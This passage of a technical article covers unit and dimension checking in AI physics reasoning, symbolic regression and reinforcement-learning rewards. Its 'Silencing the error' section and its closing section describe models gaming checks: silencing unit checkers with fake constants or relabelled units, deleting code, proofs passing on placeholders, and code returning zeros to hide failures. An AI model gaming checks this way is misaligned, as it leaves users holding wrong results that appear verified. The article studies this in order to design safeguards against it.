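| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 13.0% |

The large general models gained most from seeing the library, which suggests that unfamiliar unit notation had been a bigger obstacle for them than the physics.

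These scores are old. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) reports up to 16.5 per cent on the same problems, but only for small models like DeepSeek-Prover. On a different set of 250 physics lemmas, *PhysProver* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 34.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36.4 per cent for its own small model, trained on such proofs.

Nobody seems to have published scores on the 200 problems for the leading models of late 2026, which would probably do far better. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*, put GPT-5.6 Sol in a loop with a reviewer and a proof checker. The combined system got full marks on the theory problems of the 2026 International Physics Olympiad. It also solved 251 of 304 research-level mathematics problems in Lean, while the model alone solved 112.

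### Silencing the error

The main worry about the loop is that a model can satisfy a unit checker without correcting the physics. For example, it could make the units consistent in the earlier faulty distance formula, vt + ½at, which gave 33 metres instead of 39, and still have the wrong formula.

| Edit | Distance | Dimension check |
|---|---|---|
| none | 33 | fails |
| square the time | 39 | passes |
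| declare a to be a speed | 33 | passes |
| multiply ½at by a new constant, 1 second | 33 | passes |
| delete ½at | 30 | passes |

Only the first of the four edits fixes the formula. The other three leave the user with a wrong formula and no warning, which is worse than having no loop.

No published study seems to have measured how often models do this with unit errors, but there is evidence from other checkers. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested coding agents on code that broke a project's rules. Without a checker, the model Fable repaired 45 per cent of the violations, or 80 per cent if deleting the offending code counts as a repair. Agents can also rely too much on a checker. In one case, the checker reported only one of four broken function calls, and the smallest model fixed only that one.

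Vamshi and Yang found that Lean had compiled some proofs that used a placeholder for a missing step. With 128 attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover appeared to solve 18 problems from a mathematics competition, but 8 of the proofs used a placeholder. They found none like this among its physics proofs, perhaps because the model didn't know the physics library well enough to get one to compile.

A model can hide an error even when its code doesn't have to pass a check. In the ignition task, Gemini's code returned zeros and kept running when Cantera reported an impossible state. Unit checkers often accept zero in any unit, so they would be unlikely to flag this.

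### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is to fix the units of all inputs and outputs before the model starts, in a file it can't edit. This stops the model from falsely declaring that *a* is a speed. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues do something similar with whole problems. One agent translates a physics problem into Lean, keeping the dimensions, and another compares the translation with the original and rejects it if it leaves out a law or assumes the answer. The statement is then frozen so that the model writing the proof can't weaken it. *AutoformBench* (2026) also fixes in advance which axioms a proof may use, so the proof can't rely on placeholders.

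Even when the inputs and outputs are fixed, a model can invent a constant of 1 second to make the units of ½at match. Rescaling the program's inputs exposes the constant. If the numbers for lengths triple and those for times double, the speed of 10, the acceleration of 2 and the time of 3 become 15, 1.5 and 6, and the distance should triple from 33 to 99. The program returns 94.5 because its constant wasn't rescaled. Deleting ½at also passes this test, but it leaves the acceleration unused, which a program can report. An unused input should only prompt a closer look, because some correct formulas don't need every input. The pendulum formula, for example, doesn't use the bob's mass.

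It also helps to compare the program's results before and after each repair. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add type labels to old code, with a tool that compares the compiled programs to check that the labels haven't changed what the code does. After a unit repair, though, an unchanged result is a reason for suspicion, because either the original label was wrong or the error is still there. A person should decide which. Two of the false repairs still return 33, so the model changed only labels or multiplied by 1.

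A developer can also limit which edits the model may make. The system in *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (2025) accepts only permitted kinds of change, and after each change it rechecks the rules, the original task and the protected content together. For unit errors, the forbidden edits would include casts, new constants with dimensions, and comments that turn off a warning. Yu doesn't show the model the numbers behind a failed check, and makes the final check stricter than the one used during the loop for most of the claims.

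A unit label that the model can't edit is sometimes wrong, for example if someone labelled a column of feet as metres. The model may then distort a correct formula to fit the label. It therefore needs a way to report that a label looks wrong and stop, so that a person can check the label against the source of the data.

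## Equation generators restricted to consistent units

A program can also apply the homogeneity rule while it writes a formula, so that it never finishes an inconsistent one. Researchers have done this longest in *symbolic regression*, the search for a formula that fits a table of measurements. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a known type of formula, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression must also find the type. Kepler did this by hand for the orbit of Mars, trying about 40 other shapes before he arrived at an ellipse.

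The number of candidates makes it difficult to search for equations. With 15 symbols to choose from, there are about 10⁴¹ strings of 35 symbols. Nearly all the strings that form a formula have inconsistent units, so requiring consistent units can save a lot of work.

### Rewriting the data first

Udrescu and Tegmark (2020), in *AI Feynman*, describe a program that begins by replacing the variables with dimensionless groups. One of their examples is the law of gravity:

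$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{d^2}$$

The program receives three coordinates for each body instead of the distance d between them. With G and the two masses, that makes nine inputs. These involve three base dimensions, so by the pi theorem six dimensionless groups are enough, such as m₂/m₁ and x₂/x₁, the ratio of the bodies' x-coordinates. The program also divides the force by Gm₁²/x₁², which has units of force. It then trains a neural network to approximate the remaining function and uses the network to look for further simplifications. In this case, it finds that some of the coordinates matter only through their differences. Once the problem is small enough, the program fits a polynomial or tries short formulas one by one.

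AI Feynman found all 100 equations taken from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while Eureqa, the best competing software at the time, found 71. Without the dimensional step, AI Feynman still found 93, because the neural network could find which variables to combine. Udrescu and Tegmark conclude that the step often saves time but is usually unnecessary. They had tuned the program on these equations, and they don't report how it performed without the step on the 20 harder ones they kept for testing.

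A drawback of rewriting every variable as a pure number is that the unit rule no longer limits which ones the program can add or subtract, so it may try m₂/m₁ − x₂/x₁. Multiplied by Gm₁²/x₁², this is a consistent formula for a force, but it is long and odd in the original variables, where a search that favours short formulas would reach it late.

### One symbol at a time

*Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints* (Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis, 2023) presents PhySO, which keeps the original variables and applies the unit rule at every symbol. PhySO writes each operator before its operands, so v₀ + x/t becomes + v₀ / x t. A neural network gives every available symbol a probability. PhySO sets the probability to zero for symbols that can't lead to consistent units, then draws the next symbol at random from the rest.

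In the PhySO example, the result must be a speed, and the available symbols are +, /, cos, v₀, x and t, where v₀ is a speed, x a length and t a time. An empty box marks a part that PhySO has not written yet.

| Step | Formula so far | Dimension needed | Excluded | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ | speed | cos, x, t | + |
| 2 | □ + □ | speed | cos, x, t | v₀ |
| 3 | v₀ + □ | speed | cos, x, t | / |
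| 4 | v₀ + □/□ | any | none | x |
| 5 | v₀ + x/□ | time | cos, v₀, x | t |

A cosine is a pure number, so it can't be a speed or be added to one. At step 4 the numerator can have any dimension, because the denominator can still be chosen to give the quotient the right one. At step 5 the numerator is a length, written (1, 0, 0) in the order length, mass, time, and the quotient must be a speed, (1, 0, −1). Subtracting the second vector from the first gives (0, 0, 1), so the denominator must be a time. The generator never excludes + or /, since a sum or a quotient can have any of these dimensions.

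Tenachi and colleagues count 268 possible formulas of up to five symbols in this example, of which only 6 have the right units. A plain count gives 411 and 14, perhaps because their count leaves out some duplicates. By either count, the units rule removes more than 95 per cent of the formulas.

The limit on length can conflict with the unit rule. If PhySO draws v₀ at step 4, the denominator must be a pure number, but no single symbol in the list is one. PhySO then has to discard the formula. *Physical Symbolic Optimization* (2023), a shorter paper by the same researchers, reports that this happens to about 90 per cent of formulas early in training. The network also receives the required units as an input so that it can learn to avoid these conflicts.

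PhySO trains a new network for each problem by reinforcement learning. The network produces 10,000 formulas at a time, and an optimiser fits any free constants in them. Each formula then gets the score

$$\frac{1}{1+e},$$

where e is its typical error divided by the spread of the data. A perfect fit scores 1, and a formula that always predicts the average scores ½. Training makes the choices behind the best 500 formulas more likely, and the cycle repeats.

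### How much the unit rule helps

Tenachi and colleagues tested PhySO on 116 equations, most of them from the Feynman set, with 10,000 data points for each and at most a million attempts. PhySO recovered the exact formula in 58.5 per cent of runs. Deep Symbolic Regression (DSR), the method PhySO builds on, doesn't require consistent units and scored about 42 per cent. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because DSR's score comes from another paper, whose tests allowed half as many attempts and included a few problems from a different benchmark.

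PhySO's lead was largest with noisy data. With random errors of 10 per cent, it recovered over 53 per cent of the formulas. A system called uDSR, which had done better than PhySO on clean data, fell to 10.7 per cent, and a later version of AI Feynman fell to 0.7 per cent. Noise changes the measurements but not their units, which probably explains part of the difference.

For a cleaner test, Tenachi and colleagues removed parts of PhySO and ran each version five times on six formulas from physics and astronomy:

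| How the system picks symbols | Excludes inconsistent symbols | Formulas recovered |
|---|---|---|
| network that receives the units | yes | 100% |
| network without the units | yes | 63% |
| network that receives the units | no | 47% |
| network without the units | no | 37% |
| at random | yes | 37% |
| at random | no | 23% |

Excluding symbols helps on average, and it helps most when the network can also learn the rule. But the test covered only six formulas, and the rule hurt on one of them, the density of a dark-matter halo. Every version without the rule, even the purely random one, found that formula in all five runs. With the rule, the network that didn't receive the units found it in only two. The formula is easy to find, and the rule blocked some of the ways to reach it.

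A formula with consistent units can fit the data well and still be the wrong law. When run on real supernova observations, PhySO generated the standard formula for the expansion of the universe during its search, but it selected others that fitted better. Tenachi and colleagues don't take this as evidence against the standard formula, because nearby supernovae dominate the data and the search used only supernova observations.

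PhySO also needs the units of any unknown constants. If those units are unknown, Tenachi and colleagues suggest giving PhySO one constant with the units of each variable and letting the search combine them. For data on a gas, PhySO multiplied the constants with units of pressure and volume and divided by those with units of amount and temperature, which gave the gas constant with the correct units.

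### Penalties and repairs

Other systems generate formulas with inconsistent units and deal with them afterwards. PySR, a widely used open-source program, can add a penalty to a formula's error if its units don't match. *Constraining Genetic Symbolic Regression via Semantic Backpropagation* (Reissmann, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with two others in an evolutionary program, which alters and recombines a population of formulas and keeps those that fit best.

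- **Penalty.** The fits were worse than with no unit rule at all. For formulas of medium difficulty, the median score was up to 22 per cent lower.
- **Discarding.** Throwing out every inconsistent formula cut the share of equations recovered by 89 per cent. The random starting population contained few or no valid formulas, so the program had almost nothing to improve.
- **Repair.** Replacing the faulty part raised the share of equations recovered from 30.3 to 44.3 per cent.

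The repair method works down from the result. Suppose the program is looking for the centre of gravity of two masses and has produced

$$\frac{m_1r_1+m_2r_2}{m_1+c},$$

where c is a pure number. The result must be a length and the numerator is a mass times a length, so the denominator must be a mass. The program therefore replaces c with an expression from a stored list that has the dimension of mass.

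The program picks at random among the suitable entries, so it may insert m₁ instead of m₂. With masses of 1 and 3 kilograms at 2 and 6 metres, the centre of mass is at 5 metres, but dividing by m₁ + m₁ instead of m₁ + m₂ gives 10 metres. Both formulas have consistent units, so the program can distinguish them only by comparing each with the data.

### Units from a language model

Several newer systems still exclude inconsistent formulas outright. The system in *DISCOVER* (2026) tracks units with an existing software library, and the one in *Bayesian Symbolic Regression with Entropic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly restricts its search to valid expression trees. The search in *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* skips 71.3 per cent of candidates without evaluating them, mostly because a unit check fails near the top of the tree.

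Language models add knowledge that these searches lacked, but they don't reliably respect units. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that an earlier system, LLM-SR, kept physically meaningless terms because they fitted the data well. The review *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (2026) reports that PiSR uses a language model to score formulas for dimensional consistency. That seems a poor use of a language model, since a short program can check this exactly.

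*InsightSR* uses a language model to infer missing units and suggest starting formulas and useful combinations of variables, while PySR does the search. The system recovered 95 per cent of the 100 Feynman equations exactly from clean data. Adding noise reduced the share of problems on which its largest error stayed within a set tolerance, from 97 per cent to 68 per cent with 1 per cent noise and 37 per cent with 5 per cent noise.

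The paper doesn't compare InsightSR with a version that has no unit rule, so it's unclear how much the rule contributes to the score. The model may also have remembered some answers. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that standard benchmarks contain famous equations that language models have probably seen in training. InsightSR scored 80 per cent on a harder set, against 50 for the best earlier system. But that set includes familiar equations rearranged for a different variable, which a model could solve by rearranging equations it remembers rather than discovering them.

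*InsightSR* includes no test with wrong units, but a small example shows how they can lead to a wrong equation. A body starts at 10 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s², so after 1, 2 and 3 seconds it has covered 11, 24 and 39 metres. Suppose the language model labels the acceleration as a speed. The starting speed and the acceleration then both have units of m/s, so any formula with consistent units must make the distance proportional to the time t. The best fit of this kind gives 12.6, 25.1 and 37.7 metres. The misfit is obvious with accurate data, but someone might accept it if the data were noisy.

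If the search can add constants that have units, it can still find ½at² by giving the ½ the unit "per second". The formula then gives the right numbers, and only the constant's strange unit shows that a label is wrong. Running the search once without the unit rule can also reveal a wrong label. If an inconsistent formula fits far better than any consistent one, the labels are worth checking.

### Why free text is harder

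PhySO's results don't directly apply to a language model that answers physics questions. PhySO can test up to a million formulas against measurements, so the unit rule only has to narrow the search. A person who asks a model to derive a formula usually has no measurements to test it against. If the model writes 6πμvd for the drag on a sphere of diameter d, which is twice the correct value, the units are consistent and the person has no data that would reveal the error.

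PhySO also chooses from a couple of dozen symbols, each with a clear role in the formula, whereas a language model chooses from many thousands of word fragments, most of which have no dimension. A language model can also state a wrong relation in words, which a formula checker would miss. Even inside an equation, ordinary notation makes it harder to rule out symbols early. PhySO can reject x as the first symbol of a formula for a speed, but a language model that starts with x may go on to write x/t, which has the correct units.

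Finally, the benchmark supplies the units of every variable, whereas in free text someone has to infer them.

Units may be less useful to a language model, even when it has both the data and the correct labels. In *SymbolicLM*, Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to read a table of numbers and write the formula directly. Adding the name and dimension of each variable raised its accuracy from 42.97 to 43.75 per cent, which would be two more problems in a test of 256. The names could hardly have helped, because the researchers had assigned physical quantities at random to randomly generated formulas and kept the consistent combinations. The dimensions could have helped, but at that stage nothing constrained the model's formulas to be consistent with them. In PhySO, too, giving the network the units without excluding any symbols brought only a modest gain, from 37 to 47 per cent.

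## Rewarding models for consistent units in training

PhySO can't write a formula with inconsistent units, because its software removes every symbol that would lead to one. A language model that answers physics problems in ordinary text has no such filter, but its developers can reward it for consistent units during reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a model trained with small bonuses for units and other features did worse on most open-ended tests than a model rewarded only for correct answers. But the unit bonus was for naming units rather than for writing equations that balance, so the experiment is weak evidence about rewarding dimensional consistency.

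### Rewards relative to a group

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several complete answers to the same problem. Each answer is called a *rollout*, and a program gives it a number, the reward. The training then depends on how each reward compares with the others in its group. If the rewards have the mean $\bar{r}$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, rollout $k$ has the *advantage*

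$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes the text of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model writes 16 rollouts. If eight are correct, each correct one gets a normalized reward of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is correct, it gets +3.9 and each wrong one gets −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

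Adding the same amount to all the rewards in a group, or doubling them all, doesn't change the advantages. A bonus therefore matters only if some rollouts in the group receive it and others don't.

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer. DeepSeek-R1, a model that did well on many reasoning benchmarks, learned mainly from outcome rewards based on simple rules. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's developers chose not to judge answers with a neural network, partly because of the risk of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the developers wanted.

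A *partial-credit reward* adds points for features of the model's working. It is attractive for hard problems, where an outcome reward often gives every rollout zero. *Mimicking the Physicist's Eye* (2025) describes one for a model that looks for physical formulas, calculated as a weighted sum of scores for format, structure and an exact match. The structure score usually has the largest weight, and the model earns it by finding the right terms, such as −kx and −cv, whatever their coefficients. Those points reward part of the correct answer, whereas points for consistent units are much less specific because many wrong formulas also have consistent units.

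### Physics-R1

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, trained an open model with 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 2,268 physics problems with answers that a program can check. One version of the training used a 0/1 outcome reward. A number had to be within 1 per cent of the reference, and a formula had to be equivalent to it. The other version started from the same 1 or 0 and added four components:

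| Component | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Format | +0.10 | the final answer is in a box |
| Units | +0.15 | the solution names at least one unit, and the software recognises every unit it finds |
| Symbolic form | +0.20 | the solution contains a fraction whose top and bottom the software can read |
| Conservation | −0.25 | the answer misses a known energy or momentum balance by more than 5 per cent |

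The program then capped the total at 1.

Yang compared the two versions after 60 training steps, or about two and a half passes through the problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the open-ended answers.

| Benchmark | Untrained | 0/1 reward | With bonuses | Lead of 0/1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9 | 32.2 | 23.3 | +8.9 |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 39.3 | 45.4 | 40.5 | +4.9 |
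| PhysOlym-A | 8.0 | 25.6 | 19.2 | +6.4 |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 | −0.7 |
| PhyX, multiple choice | 73.7 | 78.0 | 78.3 | −0.3 |

The model trained with the bonuses still improved on four of the five benchmarks, but it ended up slightly worse than before on PhysReason.

### Eight rollouts to one problem

Yang illustrates the difference with eight rollouts to a problem whose answer is 19.6 newtons. The advantages in this table are recalculated from the paper's rewards:

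| Final answer | Names units | Has a readable fraction | 0/1 reward | Advantage | Reward with bonuses | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 (four rollouts) | two do | two do | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +0.96 |
| 42.0 | yes | yes | 0 | −1.00 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| 19.8 | yes | no | 0 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −0.96 |
| 42.0 | no | yes | 0 | −1.00 | 0.30 | −0.83 |
| none | no | no | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.59 |

With bonuses, the eight rewards add up to 5, so their mean is 0.625, and their standard deviation is 0.392. A correct rollout gets (1 − 0.625)/0.392, or +0.96. The paper prints +1.04 for the correct rollouts and −0.55, −1.00, −0.93 and −1.69 for the wrong ones, but no single standard deviation turns its rewards into those numbers. The recalculated values better support Yang's argument that bonuses weaken the push towards correct answers, because +0.96 is slightly below the +1.00 of the 0/1 reward,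 whereas +1.04 is above it.

The cap explains why all four correct rollouts get the same reward. A correct answer already earns 1, so bonuses for units or fractions can only offset a conservation penalty. A wrong answer starts at 0 and can gain up to 0.45. The bonuses can't lift a wrong answer above a correct one, but they do rank wrong answers against each other. Yang found that the bonuses changed the order of 14.3 per cent of rollout pairs within groups, and that 87 per cent of those changes were among wrong answers.

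The ranking has little to do with physics. The first answer of 42.0 newtons is more than twice the correct force, but training pushes the model away from it less than half as hard as the 0/1 reward would. Training pushes the model away from the answer of 19.8 twice as hard as from the first 42.0, even though 19.8 is just outside the 1 per cent tolerance.

The effect is stronger when all the rollouts are wrong. If the four wrong ones formed their own group, their mean reward would be 0.25 and their standard deviation 0.162, so the advantages would be +1.23, 0, +0.31 and −1.54. The well-formatted 42.0 would then get a larger advantage than a correct answer did in the group of eight. Yang removed the problems that the untrained model always or never solved, which probably made all-wrong groups less common in this experiment.

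### How much the comparison proves

The unit bonus was almost unrelated to homogeneity. Suppose a model calculates a distance using the faulty formula vt + ½at and writes "30 m + 3 m/s = 33 m". The solution gets the bonus because the software recognises metres and seconds, but a dimension check would reject it because it adds metres to metres per second. A derivation written only in symbols could be homogeneous and still get no unit bonus, because it contains no units. The bonus for symbolic form was just as easy to get, since a single ½ written as a fraction should be enough.

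Even the 0/1 reward probably ignored units. If an answer isn't a plain number or formula, the software uses the number at the start instead, so it would probably accept 19.6 kilograms when the correct answer is 19.6 newtons.

Yang also didn't test the components separately. The paper's table has blank rows for runs without the unit bonus, the symbolic bonus or the conservation penalty, and Yang leaves those runs for later. The unit bonus could have been harmless or even useful, while the larger bonus for fractions caused the damage.

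Chance is another possible explanation, because Yang trained with the bonuses only once. Three runs with the 0/1 reward, differing only in random seed, scored 32.2, 43.1 and 43.4 on PhysReason, a spread wider than the 8.9-point lead. But that lead was calculated from the worst of the three runs, and all three beat the run with bonuses on PhysReason, OlympiadBench and PhysOlym-A. If the rewards were equally good, the run with bonuses would come last of four on any one benchmark a quarter of the time. Coming last on three of the four open-ended benchmarks is harder to attribute to chance, although the benchmarks overlap in what they test.

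The choice of judge matters more. Yang had a second model, Qwen3-32B, mark some of the same answers. It scored the run with bonuses higher than the 0/1 run on PhysReason (53.5 to 51.9) and PhysUniBench (56.1 to 52.5). Yang suggests that bonuses produce tidy, nearly correct answers, which a lenient judge accepts. That may be part of the explanation, but the second judge also scored the untrained model 25 points higher on PhysReason than the first judge did, and no bonus had influenced those answers. The second judge didn't mark the bonus run's answers to the other two benchmarks, so it's unknown whether the leads there would hold.

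The experiment gives some reason to avoid rewarding models for how good their working looks, but it doesn't show that a reward for balanced equations would fail.

### Tests built from physical laws

A partial-credit reward can work well if the model has to get some physics right to earn it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, a separate project, reward a model for working that passes physical tests. The model first describes the problem in a fixed format, listing the objects, the conditions and the equations that apply. It then writes its solution as pseudocode, which a small translation model turns into a Python program. The reward has three parts:

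- **Modelling (weight 0.4).** A language model extracts the laws, assumptions and shared variables from the description, and a program measures how well they match a reference.
- **Solving (weight 0.4).** A program runs the translated solution and counts the share of tests it passes.
- **Answer (weight 0.2).** This is the usual outcome reward.

The tests come from 147 templates for physical laws, which software fills in for each problem. They check that conservation laws and other relations hold, that intermediate results agree with each other, and that the results respond correctly to changed inputs. None compares the dimensions of the two sides of an equation, although Yang and colleagues mention that homogeneity is easy to verify.

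One of their problems shows an error that these tests can catch and a dimension check can't. A charged ball of mass m enters a curved track of radius R at speed √(gR). On the way up, gravity does −mgR of work on it and an electric force does 2mgR, so it leaves at speed √(3gR). In one rollout, the model noticed that the vertical forces cancel, forgot the horizontal one and concluded that the speed stays at √(gR). Both results have units of speed, so a dimension check would accept either, but the work-energy test rejects √(gR).

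The test of changed inputs is closer to a dimension check. It increases R by 10 per cent while keeping g the same and requires the final speed to rise by 4.9 per cent. A formula with the wrong power of R fails, but the wrong answer √(gR) passes because it differs from the right one only by a constant factor.

Using another 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, the researchers compared several rewards. The scores are percentages on 120 PhysReason problems and 99 university-level problems from PHYSICS.

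| Reward | PhysReason | PHYSICS |
|---|---|---|
| none (untrained) | 30.0 | 18.5 |
| answer only | 32.8 | 19.2 |
| language model grades the solution from 1 to 5 | 37.1 | 23.8 |
| answer and modelling | 44.0 | 25.1 |
| answer and solving | 45.3 | 25.7 |
| all three | 47.9 | 29.0 |

Three runs of the full method with different seeds scored between 47.3 and 49.1 on PhysReason, so the result is more stable than the one for Physics-R1. The full method also outperformed the answer-only reward on OlympiadBench, whose problems come from another source, by 15.2 per cent to 6.2.

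Some of the gain comes from practice before the reinforcement learning, not from the reward. All the models in the table except the untrained one first practised on reference solutions, but only those with modelling or solving rewards practised on solutions rewritten in the new format. Without any such practice, the full method scored only 37.3 on PhysReason, compared with 31.4 for the model rewarded by a language-model judge that could see the reference solution. When that second model practised on the rewritten solutions, its score rose only to 32.9. The researchers didn't combine the rewritten solutions with an answer-only reward, which would have been the cleanest comparison.

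The tests do help with problems the model can't solve yet. With the answer reward alone, 29.9 per cent of groups had eight identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them. Adding the tests cut that to 9.3 per cent. However, the tests completely rejected 4.9 per cent of the correct solutions that ran, and the researchers estimated the false-pass rate at 15.8 per cent. In one false pass, the model correctly calculated the two frequencies that define a circuit's bandwidth, then wrote their difference as R/(2L) instead of R/L. A dimension check would also have missed this error, which is the kind the answer reward is meant to catch.

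The tests cost only half a cent per problem, but software builds them from the reference solution, so a developer can't use them on problems that nobody has solved. A dimension check doesn't have this drawback.

### Validity as a gate

A developer can also multiply the rewards instead of adding them. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained models to write programs that solve partial differential equations. Their reward is

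$$R = V \times e^{-\text{error}/0.05} \times R_{\text{phys}}.$$

V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in an array of the right shape, and 0 otherwise. It works as a *gate*, because a program that fails it gets no reward. The error is the relative difference from a reference solution. The last factor falls if the result satisfies the differential equation less well than the reference does, or suspiciously better.

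A valid program's reward depends strongly on its accuracy. Without the last factor, the reward is 0.82 for an error of 1 per cent, 0.37 for 5 per cent and 0.02 for 20 per cent. The gate doesn't check units, so a program that mixed metres and feet would pass it but earn almost no reward because its result would be inaccurate.

A model learns nothing from a gated reward if none of its rollouts pass the gate. Before training, only 6 per cent of the programs from the smallest model, which has 3 billion parameters, were valid. If failures were independent, about 61 per cent of its groups of eight would contain no valid program. Cai and colleagues therefore first trained each model on 2,048 examples of working programs.

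They also tested the gate on its own with a 7-billion-parameter model. A program counted as successful if its error was at most 1 per cent.

| Measure | Gate only | Gate times accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Successful programs, equations used in training | 58% | 71% |
| Successful programs, new equations | 3% | 10% |
| Valid programs, new equations | 29% | 45% |

Adding accuracy to the reward even made programs for new equations more likely to run. Passing a necessary test is evidently a poor training goal by itself, and the same is probably true of passing dimension checks.

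Yao and colleagues taught SymbolicLM, a symbolic regression model, to write formulas from tables of numbers. They then trained it further with rewards for how well a formula fits the data and how closely it resembles the correct one. If the formula's dimensions are inconsistent, the whole reward is zero. The dimensions come from the benchmark rather than the model.

Strict gates can hinder learning early in training. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* warns that physical constraints imposed too soon can make a model discard promising types of formula. A formula missing one factor may be nearly right, but a strict gate gives it the same reward as nonsense. The paper's method can also penalise the unneeded pieces of a formula instead of lowering the reward for all of it. A dimension checker would suit this approach because it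 can locate the plus or equals sign where the units disagree.

### Bonus, penalty or gate

A developer with a reliable dimension checker could combine it with a 0/1 answer reward by adding a bonus of 0.2 for consistent working (with the total capped at 1), subtracting a penalty of 0.2 for inconsistent working, or using the checker as a gate, so that a correct answer is rewarded only if the working is consistent. The table shows the rewards for a group of four rollouts, with the advantages in brackets.

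| Answer and working | Answer only | Capped bonus | Penalty | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, consistent | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.99) | 1 (+1.18) | 1 (+1.73) |
| right, inconsistent | 1 (+1.00) | 1 (+0.99) | 0.8 (+0.78) | 0 (−0.58) |
| wrong, consistent | 0 (−1.00) | 0.2 (−0.77) | 0 (−0.78) | 0 (−0.58) |
| wrong, inconsistent | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−1.21) | −0.2 (−1.18) | 0 (−0.58) |

Without the cap, each reward would be exactly 0.2 higher with the bonus than with the penalty. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages, so the bonus and the penalty would have the same effect on training. The cap makes the bonus useless for correct answers, so a developer who wants those answers to use consistent units throughout their working should either remove the cap or use a penalty.

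If all the model's answers to a problem are wrong, a gate makes every reward zero and the model learns nothing. With a bonus or a penalty, the rewards differ only by consistency. If half of the rollouts are consistent, those get +1 and the others −1, as if the consistent answers were right and the others wrong. Shrinking the bonus from 0.2 to 0.01 would barely change this, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's size.

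Rewarding consistent units could help if consistent working is a step towards the solution. A model that keeps writing ½at for a distance might learn to square the time. But it can earn the same reward more easily by copying F = ma from memory and guessing the answer. Yang examined 30 problems that Physics-R1 had learned to solve and found three common faults in the untrained model's answers. One was a shortcut with consistent dimensions and a wrong result, which a bonus for dimensional consistency would have rewarded.

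The choice between a bonus and a penalty also affects whether a model writes equations at all. If a solution without equations gets neither, training with a bonus encourages the model to include them, while a model trained with a penalty can avoid it by leaving them out.

A gate avoids rewarding wrong answers, but it adds little to a 0/1 answer reward. In the earlier hypothetical batch of 1,000 solutions, the check flags 10 of the 200 wrong ones and 16 of the 800 correct ones. The 10 wrong solutions already had a reward of zero, so the gate changes only the rewards of the 16 correct ones, which are false alarms. The model might learn from this to write 9.8 m/s² instead of 9.8, which would make its work easier to check but wouldn't teach it any new physics.

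A homogeneity gate is more useful before a graded reward like SymbolicLM's. A formula with inconsistent units can fit noisy data well and earn almost the full reward for accuracy. The gate removes that reward, while the remaining formulas still earn rewards based on how well they fit.

### The experiment still to do

None of these projects trained a model to solve physics problems in words with a reward for dimensionally consistent equations, or fine-tuned one on solutions in which every number has a unit. The closest example is the set of rewritten solutions in *Axiomatic World Modeling*, which name laws and conditions but weren't designed to track units. Such experiments may exist elsewhere, but the evidence here doesn't show whether either approach works.

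A fair test wouldn't be expensive. A run of Physics-R1 took about 30 hours on four graphics processors and cost about $120. Comparing an answer-only reward, a homogeneity bonus, a penalty and a gate, with three seeds each, would take 12 runs and cost about $1,440. The dimensions should come from the problem statement, not from the model. Researchers should also run the dimension checker on the wrong answers from before and after training. If fewer wrong answers fail the check but the model gets just as many problems wrong, it has learned to satisfy the checker rather than solve the problems.
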